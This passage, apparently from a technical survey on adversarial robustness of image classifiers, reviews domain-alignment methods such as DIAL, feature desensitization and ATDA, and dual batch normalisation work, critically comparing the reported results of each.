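The left side is the error on the target, here the adversarial images. The first term on the right is the error on the source, here the clean images. The last term, λ, is the joint error, the lowest total of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can reach.

The divergence $d(S,T)$ measures how much the domains differ with respect to this family of classifiers. For each pair of classifiers in the family, we compare how often the two disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates across all pairs.

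The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest joint error.

1. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the share of target inputs on which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree.
2. By the definition of $d$, that share is at most their disagreement on source inputs plus $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$.
3. They can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

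Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of $h^*$ make up λ.

In a neural network, $S$ and $T$ can be distributions of features instead of images, so training can reduce the divergence between them by changing the features. A domain classifier estimates this divergence. If the best possible domain classifier does no better than chance, the two feature distributions match.

Unlike in ordinary domain adaptation, the target domain here keeps changing as the network learns, and it is fully labelled because every adversarial image comes with a source label.

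### Gradient reversal in DIAL

Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, built a method called DIAL on this idea. The network has a feature extractor, which contains most of the layers, and two small classifiers that both take its features as input. Each training step works as follows:

1. PGD makes an adversarial copy of every clean image in the batch.
2. The feature extractor computes features for the originals and the copies.
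3. The label classifier predicts each image's class, with the source label as the target for the copy.
4. The domain classifier predicts the domain label from the same features, 0 for clean and 1 for adversarial.
5. A single backward pass updates all three parts.

The last step trains the domain classifier to tell the domains apart and the feature extractor to make this harder. A gradient reversal layer between them achieves both. It passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-r$ on the way back. Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced it in 2015 for ordinary domain adaptation.

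Write $L_d$ for the domain classifier's cross-entropy loss. The full loss is then

$$L(x,y) + \beta\,L(x',y) - r\big[L_d(x,0) + L_d(x',1)\big]$$

The feature extractor and the label classifier minimize this whole expression, while the domain classifier minimizes only its own loss, the part in square brackets. If the clean and adversarial features match perfectly, the domain classifier can do no better than give each domain a probability of one half. Its loss is then log 2, or about 0.69, per image.

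Without the bracketed part, this loss is the one used in hybrid adversarial training. A second version of DIAL replaces $L(x',y)$ with the TRADES penalty for giving different outputs on $x$ and $x'$. Levi and colleagues start with a small $r$ and raise it gradually, to 2 in the cross-entropy version and 4 in the TRADES version.

### What the domain classifier adds

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a WideResNet-34-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. Weight perturbation is a separate technique that also perturbs the network's weights during training.

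| Training method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.10% | 56.28% | 51.52% |
| DIAL, cross-entropy version | 89.59% | 54.31% | 49.85% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.60% | 53.08% |
| DIAL, TRADES version | 85.25% | 58.43% | 53.75% |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 85.36% | 59.27% | 56.17% |
| DIAL with weight perturbation | 85.91% | 61.10% | 56.78% |

The fairest comparisons are between TRADES with and without the domain classifier. In both, the classifier adds 1.8 points under PGD but only 0.6 or 0.7 under AutoAttack. Each figure is an average over three runs with a standard deviation below 0.2 points, so the gain is probably real, but PGD makes it look nearly three times as large. With a smaller network, the gain over TRADES under AutoAttack was 1.5 points on photographs of house numbers and about 1 point on CIFAR-100.

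The cross-entropy version has 4.5 points more clean accuracy than adversarial training but 1.7 points less robust accuracy. More than half of the clean gain comes from putting clean images back into the loss. When Levi and colleagues removed only the domain classifier, clean accuracy fell by just 1.8 points.

DIAL also did well against attacks it had not trained on. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5, the cross-entropy version scored 80.5%, compared with 76.8% for adversarial training. But both networks kept about 90% of their clean accuracy, so the lead seems to reflect better classification in general. The TRADES version, whose clean accuracy is close to that of the baselines, scored 76.1%, slightly below them. On images with 18 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and weather effects, DIAL beat the next-best method by an average of 4.7 points, which is also close to the cross-entropy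 version's lead on clean images.

### Adversarial Feature Desensitization

Bashivan and colleagues use alternating updates instead of a reversal layer, much like the training of generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes. Each batch leads to three updates:

1. The feature extractor and the label classifier learn to classify the clean images.
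2. The domain classifier, which also receives the true class, learns to tell clean features from adversarial ones.
3. The feature extractor learns to make adversarial features look clean to the domain classifier.

The label classifier therefore never trains on adversarial images. Any robustness has to come from the domain classifier's signal.

With $D$ for the domain classifier's score, $F$ for the feature extractor and $S(z) = \log(1+e^z)$, updates 2 and 3 lower these losses:

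$$L_D = S\big(-D(F(x),y)\big) + S\big(D(F(x'),y)\big), \qquad L_F = S\big(-D(F(x'),y)\big)$$

A high score means "clean". A second version uses the losses of Wasserstein networks, which compare average scores directly and are less likely to leave the feature extractor without a useful gradient. It gave the better results, shown here for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
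|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.92% | 40.07% | 36.14% |
| TRADES | 81.94% | 53.3% | 43.48% |
| Feature desensitization | 85.95% | 59.38% | 37.33% |

Feature desensitization leads TRADES by 6 points under PGD but trails it by 6 points under AutoAttack, where it is barely ahead of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, it also trails TRADES on CIFAR-100 and on a small version of ImageNet, and leads only on MNIST. Its accuracy drops 22 points from PGD to AutoAttack, which suggests that PGD often failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

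Bashivan and colleagues argued that their method, feature desensitization, should hold up better than adversarial training against stronger attacks. They reasoned that adversarial training lowers a lower bound on the adversarial error, because PGD finds only some of the damaging images, whereas feature desensitization lowers an upper bound. The AutoAttack results are strong evidence against this, since adversarial training lost only 4 points when the attack became stronger.

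Their best evidence for the theory comes from a different measurement, in which they varied the attack and its budget. The estimated divergence closely tracked the gap between clean and adversarial error, as one would expect from the bound, even though the domain classifier had trained only on PGD at one budget. However, a larger perturbation increases both quantities, so the correlation does not establish that reducing the estimate makes a network robust.

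### Alignment as a substitute for a stronger training attack

Earlier work compared the domains with fixed statistics and no domain classifier. Song, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, wanted to train on the single-step fast gradient sign method, which is much cheaper than PGD. Networks trained this way often resist only the attack they have seen. Their method, ATDA, adds a penalty on the difference between clean and adversarial class scores:

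$$\frac{1}{K}\,\big\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{adv}}\big\|_1 + \frac{1}{K^2}\,\big\|C_{\text{clean}} - C_{\text{adv}}\big\|_1$$

Here μ is the mean of the $K$ scores over a batch and $C$ is their covariance matrix. Another term pulls each image's scores towards the centre of its own class and away from the other centres.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, a network trained on clean and single-step adversarial images had 88.8% accuracy under the single-step attack but 7.4% under PGD. ATDA raised accuracy under PGD to 68.6% but lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points. On CIFAR-10, with half the usual budget, ATDA raised accuracy under PGD from 49.5% to 58.1%.

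Later teams could not reproduce gains of this size. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (*Adv-4-Adv*, 2021) reran ATDA on Fashion-MNIST and measured 16.5% accuracy under PGD. They suggest that differences in software, settings and data augmentation may explain the gap. Levi and colleagues measured 40.08% accuracy for ATDA under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, more than 11 points below plain adversarial training.

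Adv-4-Adv uses gradient reversal with single-step adversarial images. Zheng and colleagues also trained it on PGD images, so the benefit can be compared for weak and strong training attacks. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with a budget of 4/255.

| Images used in training | Without alignment | With Adv-4-Adv |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step attack | 51.68% | 56.35% |
| PGD | 57.92% | 58.16% |

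Alignment loses almost all of its benefit when the training attack is strong, and on CIFAR-100 it then slightly reduced robustness. Zheng and colleagues see this as natural, since they designed the method to avoid the extra computation that stronger attacks need. DIAL's small gains also fit this pattern, because DIAL trains from the start on images made with PGD, a strong attack.

### Matching class by class

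If the domain classifier ignores class, training against it can match the features of adversarial images to those of clean images from the wrong class. Suppose the network gives adversarial images of cats the features of clean trucks, and adversarial images of trucks the features of clean cats. The overall feature distributions then match, so the domain classifier does no better than chance, but the network misclassifies every adversarial image.

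This is a serious danger in ordinary domain adaptation, where the target images have no labels. It is less serious in DIAL, because the label classifier also trains on adversarial images and its loss penalises the swap. The domain classifier's gradient may still push the features of an altered cat image towards the nearest clean cluster, which the label loss must then counteract.

Researchers have used the class label to prevent this in several ways:

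- Hou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, make the domain classifier also predict the class of each adversarial image.
- Zheng and colleagues train a separate domain classifier for each class.
- Yin, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Push Stricter to Decide Better*, use one domain classifier with $2K$ outputs, such as "clean cat" and "adversarial cat". The feature extractor then learns to make an altered cat look like a clean cat in particular.

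Two comparisons support making the domain classifier depend on the class. On MNIST, Bashivan and colleagues got 97.0% accuracy under PGD when the domain classifier received the class and 90.7% when it did not. Zheng and colleagues found that a single domain classifier gave clearly lower white-box accuracy than one per class. Neither comparison used AutoAttack.

Yin and colleagues used a class-aware domain classifier. On CIFAR-10, they report 86.51% clean and 52.13% robust accuracy with it, compared with 89.75% and 49.85% with a two-way classifier. On CIFAR-100, the class-aware version improved clean accuracy by 1.8 points and robust accuracy by 4.4. But several of the two-way figures are identical to DIAL's published ones, including all three that the papers share for CIFAR-100. Levi and colleagues got those CIFAR-100 figures with a ResNet-18, while Yin and colleagues used the larger WideResNet-34-10.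 If the two-way figures came from the DIAL paper, the larger network may explain part of the CIFAR-100 gain.

Their baseline is also weak. Standard adversarial training reaches 32.36% accuracy under AutoAttack in their experiments, compared with 51.52% in the DIAL paper for the same type of network. Class-aware alignment improves on the stronger baseline by 0.6 points, instead of 20.

Hou and colleagues report the highest figure, 71.59% under PGD for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The best RobustBench entry without extra training images scores 58.09% under AutoAttack with a much larger network. The two attacks differ, but in Levi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, robustly trained networks scored only 3 to 7 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Hou and colleagues tested only simple gradient attacks, and their main label classifier does not train on adversarial images, as in feature desensitization.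 The most likely explanation for their high figure is that PGD again missed adversarial images that a stronger attack would find.

### Where the argument can fail

A domain classifier may perform at chance because it is too weak to find a difference that exists. The divergence in the bound is the largest gap over all pairs of classifiers, whereas a trained domain classifier finds only one gap, which may be much smaller. Its estimate can therefore be too low, and reducing that estimate does not guarantee that the bound on the error falls. The strength of the domain classifier also matters in practice. In Bashivan and colleagues' MNIST experiments, accuracy under PGD was 86.0% with a one-layer class-aware domain classifier and 97.0% with a three-layer one.

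Levi and colleagues compared the means and standard deviations of five randomly chosen features and found almost no difference between clean and adversarial images. However, many distributions with the same means and standard deviations are still easy to tell apart. A better check would be to freeze the trained feature extractor and train a new, larger domain classifier on its features.

The domain classifier is also trained on adversarial images from the training attack only. The bound applies separately to the adversarial distribution of each combination of attack, network and budget. A small divergence for PGD images does not imply a small divergence for images from an attack that uses a different loss, and the attacker can choose the attack after training ends.

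The joint error causes a deeper problem. Take the example with two Gaussian classes again, at the budget of 0.04 where the attack swaps the classes. The overall distribution stays the same, so the divergence is zero. But any rule's accuracy on clean data equals its error rate on attacked data, so its two error rates always add up to 100%. For the sign rule, the bound becomes

$$97.7\% \;\le\; 2.3\% + 0 + 100\%$$

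which is true but useless.

Matching the clean and adversarial feature distributions within each class does not help in this example. Clean inputs from the plus class are centred at $s = +2$ and attacked ones at $-2$. The feature $|s|$ has the same distribution for both, and also for the minus class. The distributions therefore match within each class, but $|s|$ contains no information about the class.

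Real photographs are a less extreme case, so some features can be both useful and invariant. But a network has to give up the useful, non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found to become invariant.

Bashivan and colleagues treat the joint error as a constant. That is correct for fixed features, but training changes the features, so a network can discard information in a way that reduces the divergence but increases the joint error. Levi and colleagues use a related bound with a "trade-off" term, which measures how often the best classifier for clean images disagrees with the best one for adversarial images. They note that this term does not depend on the training algorithm's output, so no training method within their framework can reduce it.

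Domain-adversarial training, which removes domain information from the features, can also make a network rely more on spurious features, according to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data from several sources, such as different institutions. A domain classifier can detect that a feature differs between sources, but not whether the source caused the difference.

### Adaptive attacks and current robust training

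Most tests of these methods have used standard attacks. Levi et al., Bashivan et al. and Yin et al. used AutoAttack, while the ATDA, Adv-4-Adv and Hou papers relied on PGD and simpler gradient methods. AutoAttack is a better test of these methods than of detectors, because the finished network doesn't use the domain classifier, so an attacker doesn't have to fool it as well.

A tailored attack could still target the features. It could take a cat and a clean photograph of a truck and look for the perturbation that brings their features closest together:

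$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \big\|F(x_{\text{cat}}+\delta) - F(x_{\text{truck}})\big\|$$

Alignment trains the network to make adversarial features look clean, and the features of a clean truck already look clean. This attack also avoids the final class scores, whose gradients may have misled PGD in the feature desensitization tests.

DIAL with weight perturbation scores 56.78% against AutoAttack, the best result among the methods tested. This is close to the 58.09% of the best RobustBench entry without extra data, which uses a larger network. But TRADES with weight perturbation reaches 56.17% without a domain classifier, so alignment adds only 0.61 percentage points. That gain is tiny compared with those from synthetic training images and larger models, which produce the leading CIFAR-10 scores of up to 74.97%.

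### Which features should move

Training can make clean and adversarial features alike by moving either set towards the other. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, directly penalised the distance between each clean image's features and those of its adversarial copy, and found that the penalty's gradient opposed the classification gradient for more than 40% of the network's parameters. Moving clean features towards adversarial ones caused most of the conflict, presumably because it damages features that already work well.

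They address this by treating the clean features as fixed when computing the penalty's gradient, so that only the adversarial features move. Bashivan and Yin and their colleagues do something similar by including only adversarial images in the feature extractor's alignment losses. DIAL's reversal layer, by contrast, pushes the clean and adversarial features toward each other.

Waseda and colleagues tested this change alone and together with separate normalisation for clean and adversarial images during training. The results are for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10:

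| Alignment penalty | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Moves both sets of features | 86.25% | 41.17% |
| Moves only adversarial features | 86.60% | 42.04% |
| Moves both, with separate normalisation | 87.13% | 47.31% |
| Moves only adversarial features, with separate normalisation | 88.27% | 47.98% |

Most of the improvement in robustness comes from separate normalisation. With a ResNet-18, moving only the adversarial features lowered robust accuracy by 1.3 points unless the network also had separate normalisation. So even a method that aims to make the features identical worked best when part of the network handled clean and adversarial images differently.

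*Robust Alignment* (2026) attributes the loss of clean accuracy to a mismatch between input images and their internal representations, rather than to a difference between clean and adversarial domains. The mismatch is especially relevant for images near a decision boundary, which adversarial training makes more complicated. The paper therefore proposes training the network to align its representations with the inputs, and predicts that this will smooth the boundary and push the classes further apart.

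## Should clean and adversarial images pass through separate parameters?

Waseda and colleagues tried to make clean and adversarial features identical, but most of their gain in robustness came from giving the two kinds of image separate normalisation layers during training. This is surprising because these layers hold a tiny share of a network's weights. The original explanation was that clean and adversarial images have different statistics, which a shared layer estimates badly. Later experiments suggest the problem is instead that one set of weights has to handle both kinds of image.

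### What a normalisation layer contains

A convolutional network computes many channels at each layer. A channel is a grid of numbers that measure how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. Batch normalisation rescales every channel, which makes training faster and more stable. For a value $x$ in a channel, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{BN}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

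During training, the layer computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over the current batch of images. The scale γ and the shift β are weights learned by gradient descent. At test time there may be only one image, so the layer uses running averages of μ and σ from training.

Dual batch normalisation keeps two copies of the mean, variance, scale and shift. During training, the domain label determines which copy a batch uses, while clean and adversarial images share all the other weights. At test time, someone has to choose a copy without knowing the label, so most studies report accuracy with each copy.

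For example, suppose a channel has a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so a shared layer with γ = 1 and β = 0 centres the clean values at −0.71 and the adversarial ones at +0.71. Two copies of the layer with separate statistics and the same γ and β would centre both at 0.

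But separate scales and shifts can do this too, even if the statistics stay shared. With γ = $\sqrt2$ for both, a shift of +1 for clean images and −1 for adversarial ones also centres both at 0. Other choices could move the two groups further apart or switch a channel off for only one of them. Separate scales and shifts are therefore more flexible than separate statistics, which can only give both groups the same mean and spread when the scale and shift are shared.

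### Clean images that damage robustness

Xie and Yuille found the problem in hybrid adversarial training on ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-152 against 30-step PGD with a budget of 16/255, four times the standard ImageNet budget, and tested it with 2,000 steps of the attack. The attack was targeted, so it had to make the network predict a particular class, chosen at random. This is much harder than causing an error of any kind, and the results are not comparable with AutoAttack scores.

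The network trained on both kinds of image had 20.9% accuracy under this attack. Removing some of the clean images from the training set improved accuracy, and removing all of them raised it to 39.2%. Dual batch normalisation achieved nearly the same gain while keeping every clean image. The table also includes results for training with the attack weakened to five steps. Logit pairing is an extra loss that encourages similar class scores for a clean image and its adversarial copy.

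| Training images and method | PGD-2000 accuracy, 30-step training attack | PGD-2000 accuracy, 5-step training attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial, shared layers | 20.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, with logit pairing | 23.0% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial only | 39.2% | 35.9% |
| Clean and adversarial, dual normalisation | 38.3% | 31.2% |

The networks with shared layers also kept losing accuracy as the test attack ran for longer, while the accuracy of the others levelled off. The shared-layer networks had probably learned to hinder short attacks more than to resist perturbations.

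Xie and Yuille explained all this with their two-domain hypothesis. If clean and adversarial images come from two different domains, a single mean and deviation describe neither one well, and the network fails to learn a representation that suits both. They gave several pieces of evidence:

- Metzen and colleagues, among others, had already trained classifiers to tell clean images from adversarial ones.
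- In 20 randomly chosen channels, the running averages of the two sets of layers were clearly different. The adversarial layers had larger means and variances.
- Group normalisation computes its statistics within each image, so it never mixes the domains. A network that used it reached 39.0% under PGD-2000, with clean images in its training set.
- With the clean layers switched on, the dual network classified 79.3% of clean images correctly, slightly more than an ordinary network (78.9%). With the adversarial layers, it managed 64.4%.

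In another experiment, they took the network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its normalisation layers on clean ones, which raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. When they instead took a network trained on clean images and retrained just its normalisation layers on adversarial ones, its accuracy under attack was 0%. Retraining the normalisation layers can therefore recover much of a robust network's clean accuracy, but making a network robust also requires training its convolutional filters on adversarial images.

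However, hybrid training with shared layers seemed to work at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and other researchers had reported the same for small datasets such as CIFAR-10. Xie and Yuille suspected that the clean and adversarial domains are closer together in these cases.

### AdvProp: using adversarial images to improve clean accuracy

The dual network's clean layers did slightly better than an ordinary network, which suggests that adversarial images could be useful even to someone who does not care about attacks. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, developed this into a training method called AdvProp. Each step works as follows:

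1. PGD attacks the network while its auxiliary normalisation layers are switched on.
2. The clean batch passes through the main layers and the adversarial batch through the auxiliary ones.
3. One update lowers the sum of the two losses.

After training, the auxiliary layers are discarded, leaving an ordinary classifier. The table shows results for EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, with and without AdvProp. The middle column shows results for training with adversarial images but no separate layers.

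| Test set | Ordinary training | Hybrid, shared layers | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult natural photographs), accuracy | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (altered textures), accuracy | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |
| ImageNet-C (blur, noise and similar), error score | 59.4% | 56.0% | 52.9% |

A larger version, EfficientNet-B8, went from 84.8% to 85.5% on ImageNet, the best result at the time without extra data.

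The benefit of separate layers depends on the network. For EfficientNet-B7, they add only 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet images, though they help more on the harder test sets. They are essential for ResNet-50, whose accuracy was 76.7% with ordinary training, 73.5% with hybrid training and shared layers, and 77.1% with AdvProp's separate layers.

Xie and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning one representation for both domains. To measure the mismatch between the domains, they classified clean images with each set of layers. The main layers did 3.4 points better in the smallest EfficientNet and 1.9 points better in B7. But this comparison uses the same images and changes only the layers, so it shows that the two sets of layers compute different functions, not that the two kinds of image differ.

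They also gave a third set of layers to images altered by ordinary data augmentation, such as rotation. This raised the smallest network's accuracy from 77.6% to 77.9% but did not improve B7's. So separate layers can also help with altered images that were not designed to fool the network.

### Taking the layer apart

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the two-domain hypothesis in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. If clean and adversarial statistics were incompatible, normalising adversarial images with statistics from clean ones should do a lot of harm. When they swapped the statistics while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.40%, compared with 22.51% without the swap.

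It is puzzling that a network with a single normalisation layer for the mixture has almost no robustness, because statistics from clean images alone work, and so do statistics from adversarial images alone. The overlooked factor is the learned scale and shift, which dual normalisation also duplicates. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained networks that duplicated only the statistics or only the scale and shift. The table gives results for the layers intended for adversarial images.

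| Duplicated part | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single layer) | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% | 93.70% | 29.86% | 0.48% |
| Everything (dual normalisation) | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% | 61.84% | 31.67% | 23.14% |
| Scale and shift only | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% | 60.02% | 30.89% | 23.43% |
| Statistics only | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% | 55.91% | 21.92% | 10.64% |

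Their other tables give 22.51% instead of 23.14% for dual normalisation under AutoAttack at 16/255. The difference does not affect any of the conclusions.

The single-layer network appears robust under ten-step PGD, but its accuracy collapses under AutoAttack. This casts doubt on the CIFAR-10 exception that Xie and Yuille mentioned. Hybrid training with shared layers fails on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, at least in this setup, but the failure is not visible when the network is tested only with PGD.

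At 16/255, duplicating only the scale and shift gives the full benefit of dual normalisation, while duplicating only the statistics gives a bit less than half. At 8/255, separate statistics alone provide 92% of the gain and a separate scale and shift provide 96%. Zhang and colleagues call their findings a refutation of the earlier claims about statistics, which is too strong for the results at 8/255.

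At 8/255, the statistics-only network is an attractive compromise when its clean statistics are switched on. It had 89.22% clean accuracy and 42.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is 6.5 points more clean accuracy and 3.2 points less robustness than full dual normalisation. At 16/255, however, the same setting had no robustness.

### The flaw in the earlier plot

Xie and Yuille's plot showed a large difference between the running averages of the clean and adversarial layers. Zhang and colleagues point out that both the images and the layers differed in this comparison, because clean images passed through the clean layers and adversarial images through the adversarial layers. Each layer's input depends on the scales and shifts of the layers before it, so two branches with different scales and shifts will have different statistics deeper in the network, even on identical images.

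To separate the effect of the images from that of the scales and shifts, they measured the statistics for all four combinations of images and layers. Clean and adversarial images had almost the same means and deviations when the scales and shifts were the same, but the statistics were far apart when the same images went through different scales and shifts. They first compared 20 channels, as Xie and Yuille had done, and then measured the difference across all layers of the network. With the adversarial scale and shift, the gap between clean and adversarial statistics stayed close to zero in every layer.

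They also compared adversarial perturbations with random noise of the same size, in a network trained only on clean images:

| Change to the image | None | Up to 8/255 | Up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, accuracy | 94.0% | 92.7% | 86.6% |
| Adversarial perturbation, accuracy | 94.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 16/255, noise and adversarial perturbations shifted the normalisation statistics by similar amounts, but noise lowered accuracy by 7 points while adversarial perturbations reduced it to zero. The size of the shift therefore cannot explain the damage. Song and colleagues found something similar when they compared likelihoods. In the example with two Gaussian classes, an attack that swaps the classes defeats the sign rule without changing any batch statistic.

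The statistics that batch normalisation estimates differ much less between clean and adversarial images than people had thought, so mixing the two should do little harm. The images still have different distributions, since detectors attached to a network's internal layers can often tell them apart.

### One network with two tasks

Zhang and colleagues instead propose a two-task hypothesis, in which hybrid training makes the shared weights serve two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness. If the conflict is between tasks, the network should process even the *same* image differently depending on the goal, whereas a conflict between domains would mean that clean and adversarial images need different preparation before the network can process them alike.

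The two sets of layers in a dual network treat the same image differently. At 8/255, the clean layers classify 94.91% of clean test images correctly, but 0.10% under AutoAttack. The adversarial layers classify 82.77% of the clean images correctly. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features, which improve accuracy on clean images but reduce it under attack. Separate scales could let the clean branch use channels that carry such features while the robust branch suppresses them. This mechanism is a guess, because these experiments do not track individual features.

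If the two-task hypothesis is right, separate parameters elsewhere in the network should also work. Zhang and colleagues kept a single set of normalisation layers, with mixed statistics, and duplicated only the final linear classifier. At 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.48% to 16.50%. They describe this as comparable to dual normalisation, although dual normalisation scores about 6 points higher. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that mixed statistics ruin hybrid training.

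If the conflict is between tasks, another way to reduce it is to make the tasks more alike. Zhang and colleagues added a loss that penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the network's outputs on a clean image and on its adversarial copy. TRADES contains a similar term. With this loss and no separate parameters of any kind, the results at 16/255 were:

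| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer | 93.70% | 29.86% | 0.48% |
| Single layer with output matching | 68.86% | 33.61% | 23.60% |
| Dual normalisation, adversarial layers | 61.84% | 31.67% | 22.51% |

The lead over dual normalisation under AutoAttack is 1.1 points, or 0.5 with the other baseline figure, so the two are about equally robust. The 7-point lead in clean accuracy is more impressive. However, the matching loss cannot give the network two modes. It produces a single compromise that lowers clean accuracy by 25 points.

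Output matching may not work as well on larger problems. Xie and Yuille tried logit pairing, which has the same purpose, on ImageNet, and it raised accuracy under attack by only 2.1 points, compared with 17.4 for dual normalisation. This does not contradict the CIFAR-10 result, because the two losses measure the difference between outputs in different ways and the experiments used different datasets and networks. But the CIFAR-10 result is not enough to conclude that a matching loss can generally replace separate parameters.

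Zhang and colleagues also took the trained dual network, kept the adversarial scale and shift, and recomputed the statistics by passing clean images through those layers. Robustness stayed the same or improved slightly, from 46.19% to 46.55% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and from 22.51% to 24.40% at 16/255. With the clean scale and shift, accuracy under AutoAttack was practically zero whichever images supplied the statistics. The learned scale and shift therefore determine whether the trained network is robust, provided the statistics match them. Copying the clean layers' stored statistics into the adversarial layers cut accuracy at 8/255 to 9.16%, because those statistics describe features that have passed through different scales and shifts.

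### A single token as the switch

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) had already found on ImageNet, in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, that clean and adversarial images don't need separate normalisation statistics. They trained a ResNet-50 using the hybrid loss and a budget of 4/255. Sharing the statistics and separating only the scale and shift gave the same robust accuracy as full dual normalisation, over 34%.

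They also tested group normalisation and layer normalisation, neither of which computes statistics across images. With all parameters shared, robust accuracy was unstable during training and fell to nearly zero by the end, although both methods should have worked under the two-domain hypothesis. Both worked once clean and adversarial images had separate scales and shifts.

This contradicts Xie and Yuille's 39.0% for group normalisation, which had been some of the best evidence for their hypothesis. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attack. They used an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, and it exposed a failure that the weaker targeted attack had missed.

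Rebuffi and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of separate parameters that would be enough, using a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. It also has a class token, which is learned during training and is the same for every image. In each layer, all the tokens exchange information. In their version, the final classifier averages the patch tokens and ignores the class token, so the class token in effect works as a setting for the whole network, affecting the answer only by influencing the patch tokens.

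Giving clean and adversarial images separate class tokens adds 768 parameters to a network that has 86 million. The table shows ImageNet accuracy, and the robust column gives accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack at 4/255.

| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial only | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Hybrid, everything shared | 82.37% | 0% |
| Hybrid, separate tokens: clean token in use | 83.56% | 0.01% |
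| Hybrid, separate tokens: adversarial token in use | 77.69% | 49.87% |

Swapping one token turns a classifier with no robustness into a fairly robust one. Duplicating all the normalisation scales and shifts instead takes about 38,000 parameters and gives nearly identical results, so the number of separate parameters hardly matters. However, training with weak, single-step attacks left the network with no robustness, even with the adversarial token.

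With the tokens, the network was 6.3 points less robust than with adversarial training alone. Putting slightly more weight on the adversarial images narrowed the gap to 4 points and raised clean accuracy to 83.76%. Under a stronger test that combined AutoAttack with another attack, this network scored 49.55% and the purely adversarial one scored 54.15%.

Because the two modes share almost everything, it is possible to blend them. Rebuffi and colleagues replace the class token with a weighted average:

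$$\phi = t\,\phi_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,\phi_{\text{adv}}$$

The network is in its clean mode at $t = 1$ and in its robust mode at $t = 0$. Values in between average the two modes' tokens, so lowering $t$ smoothly trades clean accuracy for robustness without retraining. Mixing the weights of two independently trained networks, one trained on clean images and one on adversarial images, immediately lowers both clean and robust accuracy. Averaging the outputs of the two modes gives a slightly better trade-off than averaging their tokens, but it requires running the network twice.

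A blend can also be more accurate than either mode on unusual images. Rebuffi and colleagues tested it on eight sets of ImageNet-style images, including sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted photographs. The best blend, at $t = 0.9$, averaged 61.23% accuracy, compared with 55.84% for ordinary training and 56.09% for adversarial training. They chose $t$ by its performance on these same test sets, so the result slightly overstates the blend's advantage.

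### Removing normalisation altogether

If batch normalisation is the problem, a network without it should be able to train on both clean and adversarial images. NoFrost (normaliser-free robust training), a 2022 method, trains on both after removing every batch normalisation layer, and uses other techniques to keep training stable. In published experiments, it achieved adversarial robustness with only a small loss of clean accuracy.

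Rebuffi and colleagues, citing a later discussion on the project's code page, note that removing the normalisation layers keeps clean accuracy high but hurts robustness against stronger attacks. This is unsurprising given their own experiments, in which networks with shared parameters also failed when they used group or layer normalisation, neither of which relies on batch statistics. Removing the normalisation layers avoids mixing clean and adversarial statistics, but the shared weights still have to serve both tasks.

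### What remains of the two-domain hypothesis

For any fixed attack, clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, and a network can detect the difference. That part of the hypothesis is sound, but little evidence still supports the further claim that hybrid training loses robustness because it mixes their statistics. Networks can be robust with shared statistics and can fail even when they never mix the images. The plot that seemed to show a large gap mostly reflected differences between the layers.

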